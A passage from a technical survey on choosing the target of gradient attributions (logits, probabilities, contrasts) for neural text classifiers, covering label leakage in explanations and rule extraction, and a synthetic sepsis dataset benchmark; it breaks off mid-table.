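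The match is looser for integrated gradients because the factor and the weights both change along the line from the reference input to the actual one. For document A, with an empty document as the reference, integrated gradients of the electronics probability gives "circuit" 0.481 and "just" −0.149. These add up to 0.332, the rise in probability from 0.333 to 0.665. The weighted contrast at document A gives 2 and −0.731. The signs agree, but the magnitude for "just" is 31% of that for "circuit" with integrated gradients and 37% with the weighted contrast.

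In a large network such differences can reorder the features. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applied integrated gradients to a language model's answers to 120 questions and ranked the words of each prompt by their effect on the same output word. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. The last figure is surprising because plain gradients of those two quantities at a single input differ only by a common factor and would rank the words identically. The rankings presumably disagree because integrated gradients adds up gradients from several points, and the factor changes with the probability at each point.

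### Shifting every logit

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that number varies with the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, used this to argue against logit gradients. If each logit $z_c(x)$ is replaced with $z_c(x) + g(x)$, for any differentiable function $g$, every prediction, probability and gradient of the training loss stays the same, but each logit gradient changes by $\nabla g$. Since $g$ is arbitrary, someone could make the logit gradients look like almost anything.

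In the three-class example, subtracting $3 \times \text{just}$ from every logit changes the weights of "just" from 1, 2 and 1 to −2, −1 and −2. The probabilities stay the same for every document, but when the target is a logit, "just" changes from +1 to −1 in all three documents. A contrast removes this problem because subtracting one logit from another cancels the shared term $g$.

Adding the same term to every logit can also distort the choice of features. Suppose we rank features by the root-mean-square score $\Phi_i$, computed from logits. In the original classifier, all four words score 2. Adding $10 \times \text{just}$ to every logit raises the score of "just" to 12 and moves it to the top of the ranking, even though no prediction changes.

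Whether this breaks the rule that equivalent networks should get equal attributions depends on what counts as the output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who call this rule implementation invariance, define networks as equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. The original and shifted classifiers are therefore equivalent if the outputs are probabilities, but not if they are logits.

Even if nobody adds such a function on purpose, training may introduce one, depending on the optimiser. The derivative of the usual training loss with respect to logit $c$ is $p_c$ minus the target value for that class, and these derivatives sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the last layer's weights over the classes, so the weights that produce the shared part of the logits stay as they were initialised. But many networks, including the newsgroup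 classifier of Sushil and colleagues, are trained with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, so the average can drift.

Large shared offsets occur in practice. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports raw logits of around −100 for the language model GPT-2. If attribution scores had to add up to such a logit, they would mostly reflect an arbitrary offset, so the paper subtracts the mean logit first. Shrikumar and colleagues suggested much the same in 2016, subtracting from each weight its mean over all classes. Subtracting the mean gives the contrast with the mean rival, scaled by a constant factor of $(C-1)/C$.

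Heat maps can also be manipulated deliberately. Piland and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers so that heat maps based on a single logit moved to the borders of the picture while the classifiers stayed accurate. Maps based on the contrast with the mean rival were much less affected.

### Two classes, confident predictions and wrong ones

With two classes the probabilities add up to one, so $\nabla p_1 = -\nabla p_2$. If electronics and medicine were the only classes, document A would get these derivatives:

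| Target | circuit | just |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of electronics | 0.393 | −0.197 |
| Probability of medicine | −0.393 | 0.197 |

Switching the class reverses every sign and changes nothing else. Logits don't behave like this: "just" raises both of them.

Many two-class networks have a single output, the probability of "yes". Differentiating this output for every input makes "yes" the fixed target class, even if the code doesn't specify a class. Targeting the predicted class instead requires reversing the signs of the gradient for every input that the network classifies as "no".

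With three or more classes the reversal is no longer exact, but the gradients of all the probabilities still add up to zero. For "just" in document A they are −0.163, 0.185 and −0.022. Piland and colleagues state this property for logits, where it doesn't hold in general; the weights 1, 2 and 1, for example, add up to 4. The contrast with the runner-up still reverses exactly between the top two classes, since each is the other's strongest rival. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, saw this in their heat maps. The second explanation then adds nothing to the first, and neither uses the third class.

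The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ greatly changes the sizes of the gradients without changing their signs. It is 0.24 at $p_t = 0.6$ and 0.0099 at $p_t = 0.99$, so the same contrast produces a gradient 24 times larger in the less confidently classified document. Because $\Phi_i$ squares the gradients before averaging them, one document at 0.6 counts as much as nearly 600 documents at 0.99. Including the gradients of all the classes doesn't help, because if one probability is 0.99, the others are at most 0.01 and their factors are no larger.

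Ranking features by the size of their probability gradients therefore mostly reflects the documents that the network classifies with low confidence. This may be useful for studying the borders between classes, but it distorts a summary of the whole network, because the words behind the most confident decisions may be dropped before rule induction. Using the log-odds would avoid this, because their gradient is the bracket without the factor. Selecting features by mutual information also avoids it, because it uses only the signs of the gradients.

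The predicted class and the gold class differ only on inputs the network misclassifies, so the choice of target changes the gradients only for those inputs. The newsgroup classifier has an average F-score of 0.82 on the test documents, which suggests that it misclassifies a little under a fifth of them. Sushil and colleagues used the gold class only for the training documents, where a network normally makes far fewer mistakes, so using it probably changed the gradients for only a small part of their data.

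### Document A under different targets

Both words in document A have the value 1, so gradient times input equals the gradient:

| Target for document A | circuit | just | Signed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of electronics | 2 | 1 | +1, +1 |
| Electronics minus mean rival | 2 | −0.5 | +1, −1 |
| Electronics minus weighted rivals | 2 | −0.731 | +1, −1 |
| Electronics minus medicine (the runner-up) | 2 | −1 | +1, −1 |
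| Electronics minus space | 2 | 0 | +1, 0 |
| Probability of electronics | 0.445 | −0.163 | +1, −1 |
| Logit of medicine | 0 | 2 | 0, +1 |
| Probability of medicine | −0.326 | 0.185 | −1, +1 |

"Circuit" is evidence for electronics over every other class. In the same document, "just" raises the electronics score, but it raises the medicine score more and the space score by the same amount as electronics. The sign of its attribution therefore depends on whether the target is the electronics score alone or the difference between that score and another class's.

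The choice between probability and logit affects how to read the published rules. If Sushil and colleagues differentiated the probability, their electronics rule "just = −1 and use = 1" doesn't show that "just" counts against electronics independently of the other classes, which would be a claim about the logit.

Suppose that the correct label of document A is medicine, so the classifier got it wrong. The probability of the predicted class gives "circuit" +1 and "just" −1, while the probability of the gold class gives −1 and +1. If a second copy of the document had the correct label electronics, the gold-class target would give it the original signs. The network computes the same output for both copies, but the rule inducer receives opposite features for them because the gold-class target depends on the label, which comes from outside the network.

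The labels that the rules must reproduce then matter a great deal. If the rules use gold-class signs to reproduce the network's predictions, a correct rule for document A is

IF "circuit" = −1 THEN electronics

which looks absurd, since "circuit" is the reason for the prediction. If they reproduce the correct labels instead, as in the variant by Sushil and colleagues, the rule becomes

IF "circuit" = −1 THEN medicine

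This describes a medicine document in which the word "circuit" moved the prediction away from the correct class. This does not mean that the network associates "circuit" with medicine.

The signs of "just" in all three documents show which rules each target makes possible. Documents B and C, which the classifier assigns to medicine and space, have correct predictions here, and A again has the label medicine:

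| Target | A | B | C | Rules that "just" can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of predicted class | +1 | +1 | +1 | None |
| Probability of predicted class | −1 | +1 | −1 | "just" = +1 → predicted medicine |
| Probability of electronics | −1 | −1 | −1 | None |
| Probability of gold class | +1 | +1 | −1 | "just" = +1 → labelled medicine |

A word with the same sign in every document has no information gain, so RIPPER ignores it. "Just" becomes useful to RIPPER only when the class used to compute the sign varies from document to document. The sign then partly conveys which class was used, which is a form of label leakage.

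A fixed-class target is arguably the natural choice for one-vs-rest rules. A rule set for electronics could use signs computed for electronics in every document, so "dose = −1" would mean that the document contains "dose" and the word counts against electronics. This requires a separate gradient for each class, but Sushil and colleagues already compute the gradients of all outputs when they rank features by $\Phi_i$.

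### The case for logits

Simonyan and colleagues gave an early reason for using logits when generating images that maximise a class score. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so they differentiated the logit to concentrate on the class itself. They reported that images made from the probability were less striking. Their argument is sound for generating images, but an explanation of a decision also has to account for the fall in other classes' scores, because the prediction depends only on the differences between logits.

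A more practical worry is that gradients can vanish. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that probability gradients tend towards zero when the network is nearly certain, which harms methods that look at only one input point. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains logits partly for this reason. Using the log-odds avoids the problem and keeps the contrast. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also uses the log-odds when tracing a language model's outputs to its training data, because their gradient with respect to the logits stays away from zero, while that of the usual loss shrinks with $1-p$. Vanishing gradients hardly matter for signed features, since a small derivative has the same sign as a large one unless it is lost to rounding.

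Integrated gradients doesn't vanish in this way, but saturation still affects how its scores compare across inputs. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues showed this problem for their own method with a two-class probability that depends on the sum of two inputs, and integrated gradients gives the same numbers. With inputs of 50 and 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and the first input gets a score of 0.5. With inputs of 100 and 100, the probability rises by the same amount, but each input gets only 0.25, although the first has doubled. For the logit, the first input's scores would be 50 and 100. Shrikumar and colleagues argue for using logits, but they recommend subtracting the mean contribution over all classes to restore the comparison between classes.

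Srinivas and Fleuret argue that logit gradients can be arbitrary, but they partly defend logits by explaining why these gradients usually look sensible. One can treat $e^{z_c(x)}$ as an unnormalised estimate of how common inputs like $x$ are in class $c$. When all the classes are equally common, the logit gradient then shows which changes would make the input more typical of the class. In experiments on small photographs in 100 classes, gradients became more structured and more explanatory when training brought this implicit estimate closer to the data, and less so when training moved it away. On this view, rules based on logits would describe which posts are typical of electronics under the network's implicit estimate. That is useful, but it doesn't explain why the network classifies a post as electronics rather than medicine.

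### The case for probabilities

The shift argument is the strongest reason to prefer probabilities, but Lerma and Lucas add another reason, based on training. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is $-\nabla p_t / p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the gold class, so the gradient of that one probability captures a feature's whole effect on the loss. With logits, one would need the gradients for every class.

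They also reject the view that logits are the network's real outputs and probabilities just a convenient way to display them, because the loss function applies softmax even in programs whose networks return logits. A defender of logits could reply that how a network was trained doesn't determine what someone wants to know about it. But if the question is which class wins, a single logit is still not enough, because the answer depends on differences between logits.

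Lerma and Lucas recommend using logits with methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, and probabilities with methods that average gradients along a path, such as integrated gradients. A later result in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) is consistent with the advice on path methods, since switching one from probabilities to logits lowered its score on a perturbation test in all nine settings. Lerma and Lucas also suggest log-probabilities, though in preliminary trials these mostly gave heat maps like those for probabilities.

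Contrasts also have a weakness, because someone must decide how to weight the rival classes. Wang and Wang object that averaging the rivals blurs the comparison. With 200 bird species, each rival had a weight of only 1/199, and the heat maps looked almost the same as those for the single logit. Piland and colleagues found a similar resemblance with 1,000 classes but considered it an advantage, because they wanted a replacement for the usual maps that was harder to manipulate. Softmax weights follow the network's probabilities, so in an uncertain case they emphasize the classes that nearly won. They also change from one document to the next, and the sign of "just" may change with them even if every logit gradient stays the same.

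None of this applies when each class's probability depends only on its own logit. Networks that can give one post several topics usually work this way, with a separate yes-or-no probability for each topic. The gradient of the probability is then $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit, with no terms from other classes subtracted, so the two gradients always have the same signs.

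## When an attribution reveals the class it was computed for

When attributions are computed for the predicted class, "just = +1" picks out the medicine document in the three-document example, even though deleting "just" from all three documents would not change any prediction. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) describes the general problem, called label leakage, in which an attribution computed for a class can reveal information about that class.

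### Attributions with and without a class

In their terms, a method is class-dependent if its scores change with the class being explained. If $e(x, c)$ is the list of scores for input $x$ and class $c$, then $e(x,c) \neq e(x,c')$ for some pair of classes $c$ and $c'$. Integrated gradients and all the other gradient methods described so far are class-dependent. The scores of a class-independent method, $e(x)$, depend only on the input.

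The predicted-class target counts as class-independent under this definition, even though it computes scores for a class. The network determines that class, $\hat y$, from the input, so $e(x, \hat y)$ is a function of $x$ alone. The gold-class target, by contrast, depends on both the input and the correct label.

To test whether information leaks, Jethani and colleagues keep the features with the highest scores, hide the rest, and measure how well the visible ones predict the correct label $y$. They use the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, averaged over the data. It is never above 0, and higher is better. Below, $F(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of the label given the whole input, and $x_{\text{top}}$ is the visible part.

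### What the three lemmas establish

Lemma 1 states that if the correct label is the target, a few features can appear to predict the label better than the whole input does. For some class-dependent method and some distribution of data,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x_{\text{top}(e(x,y))})\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x)\big].$$

Hiding part of an input cannot add information about the label, so the improvement must come from the label's influence on which features stay visible.

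The proof uses an input with two features. The first, $x_1$, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the second, $x_2$, is always ½, and the label is 1 with probability $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. The method shows $x_1$ when it favours the correct label and $x_2$ when it does not. Suppose that $x_1$ is 0.1 and the label is 1. The full input gives this label a probability of 0.3, but the explanation shows only the constant $x_2$, which gives it a probability of 0.5. When $x_1$ favours the correct label, the explanation shows $x_1$, and the probability is the same as with the full input. The explanation therefore never gives the correct label a lower probability than the full input does, and sometimes gives it a higher one. The average log-likelihood is −0.65 with both features and −0.55 with only the one that the method shows.

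Jethani and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hospital discharge note containing the words "pt denies chest pain". The patient's chance of readmission might be 55%. An explanation computed for readmission gives "denies" a low score, because the word makes readmission less likely. A reader who sees the note without "denies" would think the patient has chest pain, and might put the chance of readmission at 80%.

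Lemma 2 states that no class-independent method can produce the inequality above, whatever the data. The label affects the explanation only through the input, and processing an input cannot increase the information it contains about something else:

$$I(y; x) \ge I(y; x_{\text{top}(e(x))}).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, as in the feature-selection formula earlier. Because the predicted-class target counts as class-independent, the lemma covers it too.

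Lemma 3 limits this reassurance. With the predicted class as the target, the explanation can still make that class look more likely than it is for a particular input:

$$F(\hat y \mid x_{\text{top}(e(x,\hat y))}) > F(\hat y \mid x) \quad \text{for some } x.$$

The example in the proof has two yes-or-no features. Class 1 is certain if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise, so the best prediction is always class 1. The method shows $x_1$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2$ otherwise. When both features are 0, the reader sees only $x_2 = 0$. Since $x_1$ is 1 in 80% of inputs, class 1 appears to have a probability of 0.9 instead of its true value of 0.5.

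Lemma 3 is weaker than Lemma 1 because it needs only one input where the probability is too high. A method that always showed $x_1$, regardless of class, would also meet this condition, because when both features are 1, seeing only $x_1$ suggests a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5. Hiding any informative feature makes a class look too likely for some inputs and too unlikely for others. Class-dependent methods are a particular concern because they tend to hide evidence against the chosen class, which pushes the errors towards overconfidence.

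### Experiments on medical data

Jethani and colleagues tested these ideas on three tasks: detecting a conduction disorder in 21,430 ten-second heart traces, grading diabetic eye disease on a five-level scale in 88,702 retinal images, and predicting readmission within 30 days from 5,926 discharge notes.

The comparison covered seven class-dependent methods. Three of them, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, use gradients. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Grad-CAM uses gradients at an inner layer of an image network. The other four, LIME, SHAP, SHAP-S and FastSHAP, estimate importance by hiding parts of the input.

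The other three methods, SHAP-KL, FastSHAP-KL and REAL-X, are "distribution-aware". They identify features that keep the probabilities of all classes close to their values on the full input, rather than features that raise the probability of one class.

For each method, they drew an inclusion curve, which shows the log-likelihood as the visible share of features rises from 0 to 100%. A network may behave oddly when features are missing, so they scored the partial inputs with a second network trained on randomly masked data. When no features were hidden, this second network performed about as well as the original on all three tasks.

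When the correct label was the target, many of the class-dependent methods did better with a subset of the features than with all of them, on all three datasets. Lemma 1 predicts this, but the second network might also be better at handling small inputs. The distribution-aware methods help separate the two explanations because they cannot leak the label on average, so any rise above their full-input score must be an estimation error. FastSHAP-KL rose slightly above it on the retinal images and SHAP-KL on the discharge notes, but by less than the class-dependent methods did. Jethani and colleagues conclude that most of the class-dependent methods' excess is leakage.

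The retinal result deserves some caution, however. A later paper that shares an author with this one, *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024), cites it as a case where estimation error lets partial inputs score higher than full ones.

Gradients could leak so much in the two tasks with yes-or-no answers because the probabilities of "yes" and "no" have opposite gradients. Integrated gradients therefore ranks the features for "yes" in the reverse of their order for "no". If the correct label decides which ranking to use, the top features for a positive case are the bottom features for an otherwise identical negative one.

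The results were mixed when Jethani and colleagues used the predicted class instead. The table gives the area under the inclusion curve, which is the average log-likelihood over all the sizes of visible subset:

| Method | Heart traces | Retinal images | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |
| Best method | −0.068 (REAL-X) | −1.400 (FastSHAP-KL) | −0.614 (LIME and SHAP-S) |

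The distribution-aware methods scored better on average on the heart traces and the retinal images, while the class-dependent methods did so on the discharge notes. REAL-X's lead on the heart traces is not meaningful, because Grad-CAM scored −0.069 and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. Integrated gradients came second on the retinal images but second to last on the heart traces. On the discharge notes, all the methods scored within 0.021 of one another.

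The retinal scores are also poor in absolute terms. Giving each of the five grades a probability of 20% would score −1.609, and five of the ten methods did worse. A likely reason is that 73.5% of the training images were healthy, while the test images were evenly divided among the grades.

These areas measure how well the visible features predict the correct label, so they do not test Lemma 3, which is about whether the predicted class looks too likely.

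### From hidden features to signs

Jethani and colleagues do not discuss rule extraction. The consequences for rules described here are derived from their definitions and the 2018 method of Sushil and colleagues, not from experiments.

In the medical experiments, the label leaked through the choice of which features to hide. In the signed features of Sushil and colleagues, the class leaks through the sign, because every word that occurs in a document is kept and marked +1 or −1. If the three documents are equally common, the presence of "just" gives no information about the predicted class, but its sign, when computed for the predicted class, gives 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify that class.

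Now suppose that medicine is the fixed target for every document. Differentiating the probability of medicine gives these signs:

| Document | circuit | dose | orbit | just | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Electronics |
| B | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | Medicine |
| C | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | Space |

"Just" is +1 in all three documents, which is correct because the word favours medicine wherever it occurs. It therefore no longer distinguishes between the documents, and "dose = +1" is the only single condition that identifies the medicine document.

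The leak is complete in a linear classifier with two classes. Let the difference between the two logits be $d = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, and let $m$ be +1 if the classifier predicts the first class and −1 if it predicts the second. The derivative of the predicted class's probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_{\hat y}}{\partial x_i} = m \, p_1 p_2 \, w_i.$$

The probabilities and the value of any word that occurs in the document are positive, so the signed feature of such a word is $s_i = m \cdot \operatorname{sign}(w_i)$. Anyone who knows the sign of the weight can work out the prediction from this one feature.

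For example, suppose that every document contains "the", and that its weight is 0.001 in favour of electronics over medicine. The rule set

IF "the" = +1 THEN electronics, ELSE medicine

then has a fidelity of 100%, although "the" has almost no influence on the predictions. RIPPER would have every reason to choose this condition. It covers all the electronics documents and no others, and no condition can have a higher information gain than that.

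With the gold-class target, $m$ stands for the correct label instead, and the same rule reproduces the correct labels perfectly. It would do so even if the classifier got 30% of the documents wrong, or if it were untrained, with random weights. This is the most extreme case of the effect in Lemma 1.

Taking the gradient of the predicted class's logit does not reliably keep an attribution from revealing that class. In the linear classifier, the sign of a word's attribution changes with the prediction only if the word's weights in the two logits have opposite signs. If "just" has weights of 1 for electronics and 2 for medicine, its attribution is positive for both classes, so the sign does not reveal the prediction. Subtracting $1.5 \times \text{just}$ from both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the weights to −0.5 and 0.5, and the sign then reveals every prediction.

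With more than two classes, the sign of a single word's attribution is usually not enough to identify the predicted class. In a linear classifier, a word still gets +1 whenever the classifier predicts the class for which the word has the highest weight, and −1 whenever it predicts the class for which the word has the lowest. For the classes in between, the sign depends on the rest of the document. Hidden layers weaken the link between sign and class further, because the same word can favour a class in one document and count against it in another. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much the signs still reveal about the predicted class in a trained network.

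### Why Lemma 2 does not protect fidelity

Lemma 2 covers the predicted-class target but does not rule this out, because it is about the correct label rather than the network's prediction, which is what fidelity measures. The full input determines that prediction completely, so no explanation can do better than the full input. A single sign that reveals the prediction does equally well. The inequality in Lemma 2 still holds, but it places no useful limit on fidelity.

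For rules, the more useful comparison is with the words a rule mentions. In the problem that Puli and colleagues call encoding, knowing which features an explanation selected helps to predict the label, even when one already knows the values of those features. They imagine distinguishing pneumonia from a cold with a method that shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it is not. Neither fact is evidence of pneumonia, but the choice between them reveals the diagnosis.

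Their definition is about selecting features, but the same test works for signs. A signed feature encodes the prediction if

$$P(\hat y \mid x_i, s_i) \neq P(\hat y \mid x_i).$$

If we know only that "just" is present, the probability that the classifier predicts medicine is one third. If we also know that the word's attribution has sign +1, the probability is 1. Here we use the network's prediction $\hat y$ in place of the correct label. Puli and colleagues recommend a similar substitution for explaining a model rather than the data, but they sample labels from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely class.

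Such rules also cannot classify a new document, because finding the sign of "just" requires running the network, which already gives the predicted class. They can still be used as a summary, and a defender could add that "just = +1 → medicine" correctly records that the word favours medicine over the other two classes. But readers could mistake the rule for a reason behind the classifier's decisions, which it isn't in these documents.

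### Leakage when a network selects the features

Researchers first studied this kind of leakage in systems that learn to explain, where a selector network chooses a few features of each input and a predictor network classifies the input from those features alone. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) showed that if the two networks train together, the selector can pass its own prediction to the predictor through its choice of features. One such system identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel per image.

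The position of masked features can reveal a class even without a second network that learns to cooperate. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A reasonable attribution highlights the object. Masking the highlighted pixels leaves a gap whose position still shows the class, and a classifier retrained on the masked images can use that position.

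Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, worked out exactly when a selection is free of leakage. They require that it reveal nothing about the label, or about the values of unselected features, beyond what the selected values already show. They prove that a method meets this requirement if and only if the probability of each selection depends on the selected values alone:

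$$P(h \mid x_{\text{in}}) = P(h \mid x_{\text{in}}, x_{\text{out}}, y),$$

where $h$ is the selection, and $x_{\text{in}}$ and $x_{\text{out}}$ are the selected and unselected values.

They then built a problem with ten yes-or-no features and calculated the best accuracy that any leak-free method could reach with a given number of features. All four existing methods they tested exceeded this limit, so all four must leak. One of them, TabNet, made perfect predictions from two features, which the formula for the labels makes impossible without leakage. Their own method, SUWR, stayed within the limit. It selects features in steps, using only the values of those already selected, so it selects the first without using any feature values.

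REAL-X was among the four methods that leaked, although it was designed to prevent leakage and Jethani and colleagues class it as distribution-aware. Puli and colleagues also found that it encodes. They tested it on images in which a colour determines which of two animal pictures supplies the label, and allowed it to select one patch. REAL-X used the colour to choose the right picture but selected a patch that showed only the picture.

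*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) nevertheless lists REAL-X as a method that avoids leakage. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the definition of leakage. Ellinson and colleagues are concerned with a predictor that learns to exploit the selector's choices, which REAL-X prevents by training its predictor separately. Oosterhuis and colleagues count any information that the selection itself reveals. The Hide&Seek method replaces unselected features with random draws from the data instead of a fixed value such as zero, which makes it much harder for a predictor to detect which features were replaced. Ellinson and colleagues saw no leakage in their experiments, but this simple form of replacement does not guarantee that there is none.

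EVAL-X, a test that the 2021 paper introduced to detect label encoding, can miss it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found two ways of encoding the label that get the best possible score on the test.

A feature's name can also mislead readers about where its information comes from. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) examines image classifiers that explain a decision by pointing to parts of the picture. When the classifiers had to process each part in isolation, ProtoViT's accuracy fell to between 0.2% and 10.6% on eight datasets, and two others lost between 14 and 67 percentage points. Their representations of the parts had evidently contained information from elsewhere in the image. Similarly, the signed feature for "just" is named after one word, but its value depends on the whole document.

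If the condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues were applied to signs, the sign of a word could depend only on that word's own value, so a word that is either present or absent would need the same sign in every document that contains it. This would stop the leak but also remove real information. For example, "infection" may count towards a diagnosis in one note and against it in another because of the word "no", and a rule inducer needs to capture that change of sign. A more reasonable aim is to keep signs from changing merely because the target class does.

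### Remedies for rules

The simplest remedy is to compute attributions for a fixed class, which already suits one-vs-rest rules. Jethani and colleagues endorse this for questions about a specific class, such as which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop a bacterium from growing.

Computing attributions for a fixed class removes the direct leak, but the sign of a word's attribution can still depend on other words. Suppose a word has weights of 1 for electronics, 2 for medicine and 0 for space, and the target is the probability of electronics. The sign is +1 if space has a higher logit than medicine in that document, and −1 if it has a lower one. The sign correctly describes how the word affects the probability of electronics, but it also reveals which rival class is stronger, and the words responsible for that may not appear in the rule. Using a fixed difference between two logits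 as the target avoids this in a linear model, because the sign is then the same in every document.

Distribution-aware scores look like a natural alternative, but they don't solve the problem for signed features. SHAP-KL assigns each subset of features $S$ the value

$$v(S) = -\sum_c p_c(x) \log \frac{p_c(x)}{p_c(x_S)},$$

where $p_c(x_S)$ is the probability of class $c$ when only those features are visible. The value is 0 if the subset gives the same probabilities as the full input, and negative otherwise. A feature's score is its Shapley value, the average change in $v$ when the feature joins a subset of the others.

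With hidden words set to zero, the scores for "just" are −0.07 in document A, 0.26 in B and −0.07 in C. The signs are the same as with the predicted-class target, and "just = +1" still identifies medicine. This happens because the formula weights each class by its probability for the full document. If the network is nearly certain of one class, the score is almost the same as one computed for that class's log-probability. Jethani and colleagues designed SHAP-KL to select features that represent all the probabilities fairly, and this result is not evidence against using it for that purpose.

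SHAP-KL is also slow, taking more than four days to explain 2,500 retinal images. FastSHAP-KL explained them in half a minute, but after two days of training.

Two other approaches avoid choosing a target class. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) gives each feature a vector that describes its effect on the relative probabilities of all the classes. A rule inducer could use the parts of this vector as separate features with fixed meanings, although each word would then need several features. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) masks an image before classifying it, so the mask is not computed for a predicted class. The resulting masks often cover more of the image than ordinary attributions do, and they show which features were sufficient for the prediction rather than all those that contributed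 to it. A mask that depends on the whole image could still encode the class in its shape.

The safest remedy for rules is to use gradients only to choose the features, and give the rule inducer the original feature values. Sushil and colleagues already use gradients to shortlist words, and the inducer could work with the presence or absence of those words instead of their signs. Puli and colleagues point out that an explanation cannot encode anything if it selects the same features for every input. The shortlist has to be the same for all documents, because keeping the ten highest-scoring words of each document would reintroduce the leak.

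With original values, the rule for medicine becomes "dose is present", which anyone can check by reading the document. However, the rule inducer no longer has information about which way a word pushes the prediction, and it may select a word that merely tends to occur alongside the ones that matter. Selecting words by gradient helps exclude such a word if the network ignores it completely. Suppose every medicine document contained both "dose" and "patient", but the network gave "patient" a weight of zero in every logit. A rule inducer with only the documents and predictions could not distinguish the two words, whereas a gradient ranking would put "patient" last. If the network uses both words, the ranking keeps both, and the inducer may still select the less important one.

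## Experiments in which the right answer is known

With real documents, it is hard to tell whether a rule names the words the network used or words that merely occur alongside them. Researchers therefore also build datasets in which they decide which features determine the label, and check whether attributions or rules recover those features. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) note in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that equally faithful explanations can conflict, so high fidelity can't replace this check.

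The right answer can be about the data (which features determine the label) or about the model (which features influence its output). Someone who designs a dataset knows only the answer about the data. If the network has learned a shortcut, an attribution that matches the labelling rule is wrong about the network.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues determine the second kind by removing one part of a synthetic input at a time and measuring how much the model's output changes. This method would count both inputs of the saturated OR network described earlier as unimportant.

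### A sepsis dataset with a known labelling rule

In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) compared extracted rules with the rule that determined the labels. They tested UNRAVEL, their method for recurrent networks, on a dataset they built about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The dataset contains 70,000 artificial documents, each made of 17 sentences of 3 to 15 words taken from MIMIC-III, a freely available collection of hospital notes.

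In 50,000 of the documents, one sentence mentions an infection, such as meningitis. Six more each mention one sign of inflammation: abnormal temperature, an abnormal white-cell count, altered mental status, tachycardia (a fast heartbeat), tachypnea (fast breathing) or hyperglycemia (high blood sugar). The remaining ten sentences contain no keywords, and neither does any sentence in the other 20,000 documents. The labelling rule is

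IF the infection is not negated AND at least two signs of inflammation are not negated THEN septic, ELSE non-septic

The rule labels 49% of the documents as septic. A language-processing program called CLAMP detects whether a term is negated, as in "no signs of infection", but it sometimes makes mistakes. To match every label, a network would have to learn these mistakes as well as the rule. Sushil and colleagues wanted this noise because real records are noisy too.

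They trained four LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a common type of recurrent network) on 80% of the documents, with 50 or 100 hidden units and word embeddings of 50 or 100 dimensions. They first checked whether the gradients pointed to the right words. The gold terms for a document are its keywords and any words that negate them. If a document has $k$ gold terms, the score is the percentage of gold terms among the $k$ words with the largest absolute attributions. The results for three of the networks, with the three ways of pooling a gradient over the embedding dimensions, were:

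| Hidden units, embedding dimensions | Network accuracy (%) | L2 norm | Sum | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50 | 95.5 | 23.7 | 21.5 | 35.4 |
| 50, 100 | 92.0 | 38.2 | 33.5 | 50.2 |
| 50, 50 | 92.4 | 26.5 | 25.1 | 36.1 |

The dot product, which is gradient times input, did best every time, but even in its best result, half of the top words were not gold terms. The fourth and largest network, with 100 hidden units and 100 dimensions, was nearly five percentage points more accurate than the network that recovered the most gold terms, but it recovered only about half as many.

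Sushil and colleagues suggest that the larger network relied on words outside the gold set, and they give reasons to distrust the set. The set leaves out punctuation, which helps to show where a negation ends, and it includes all of "no signs of" when "no" might be enough. A low score could therefore mean that the gradients are wrong, or that they are right about a network that doesn't need all the gold terms.

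This test also ignores the signs of the attributions. With only two classes, recovery scores based on probability gradients would therefore be the same whichever class was the target.

### Two rules with 99.97% fidelity

Next, Sushil and colleagues extracted rules from all four networks and measured their fidelity on the test documents. For comparison, they also learned rules without gradients, from the presence or absence of the most frequent skipgrams:

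| Hidden units, embedding dimensions | Fidelity with gradients (%) | Rules | Fidelity without gradients (%) | Rules |
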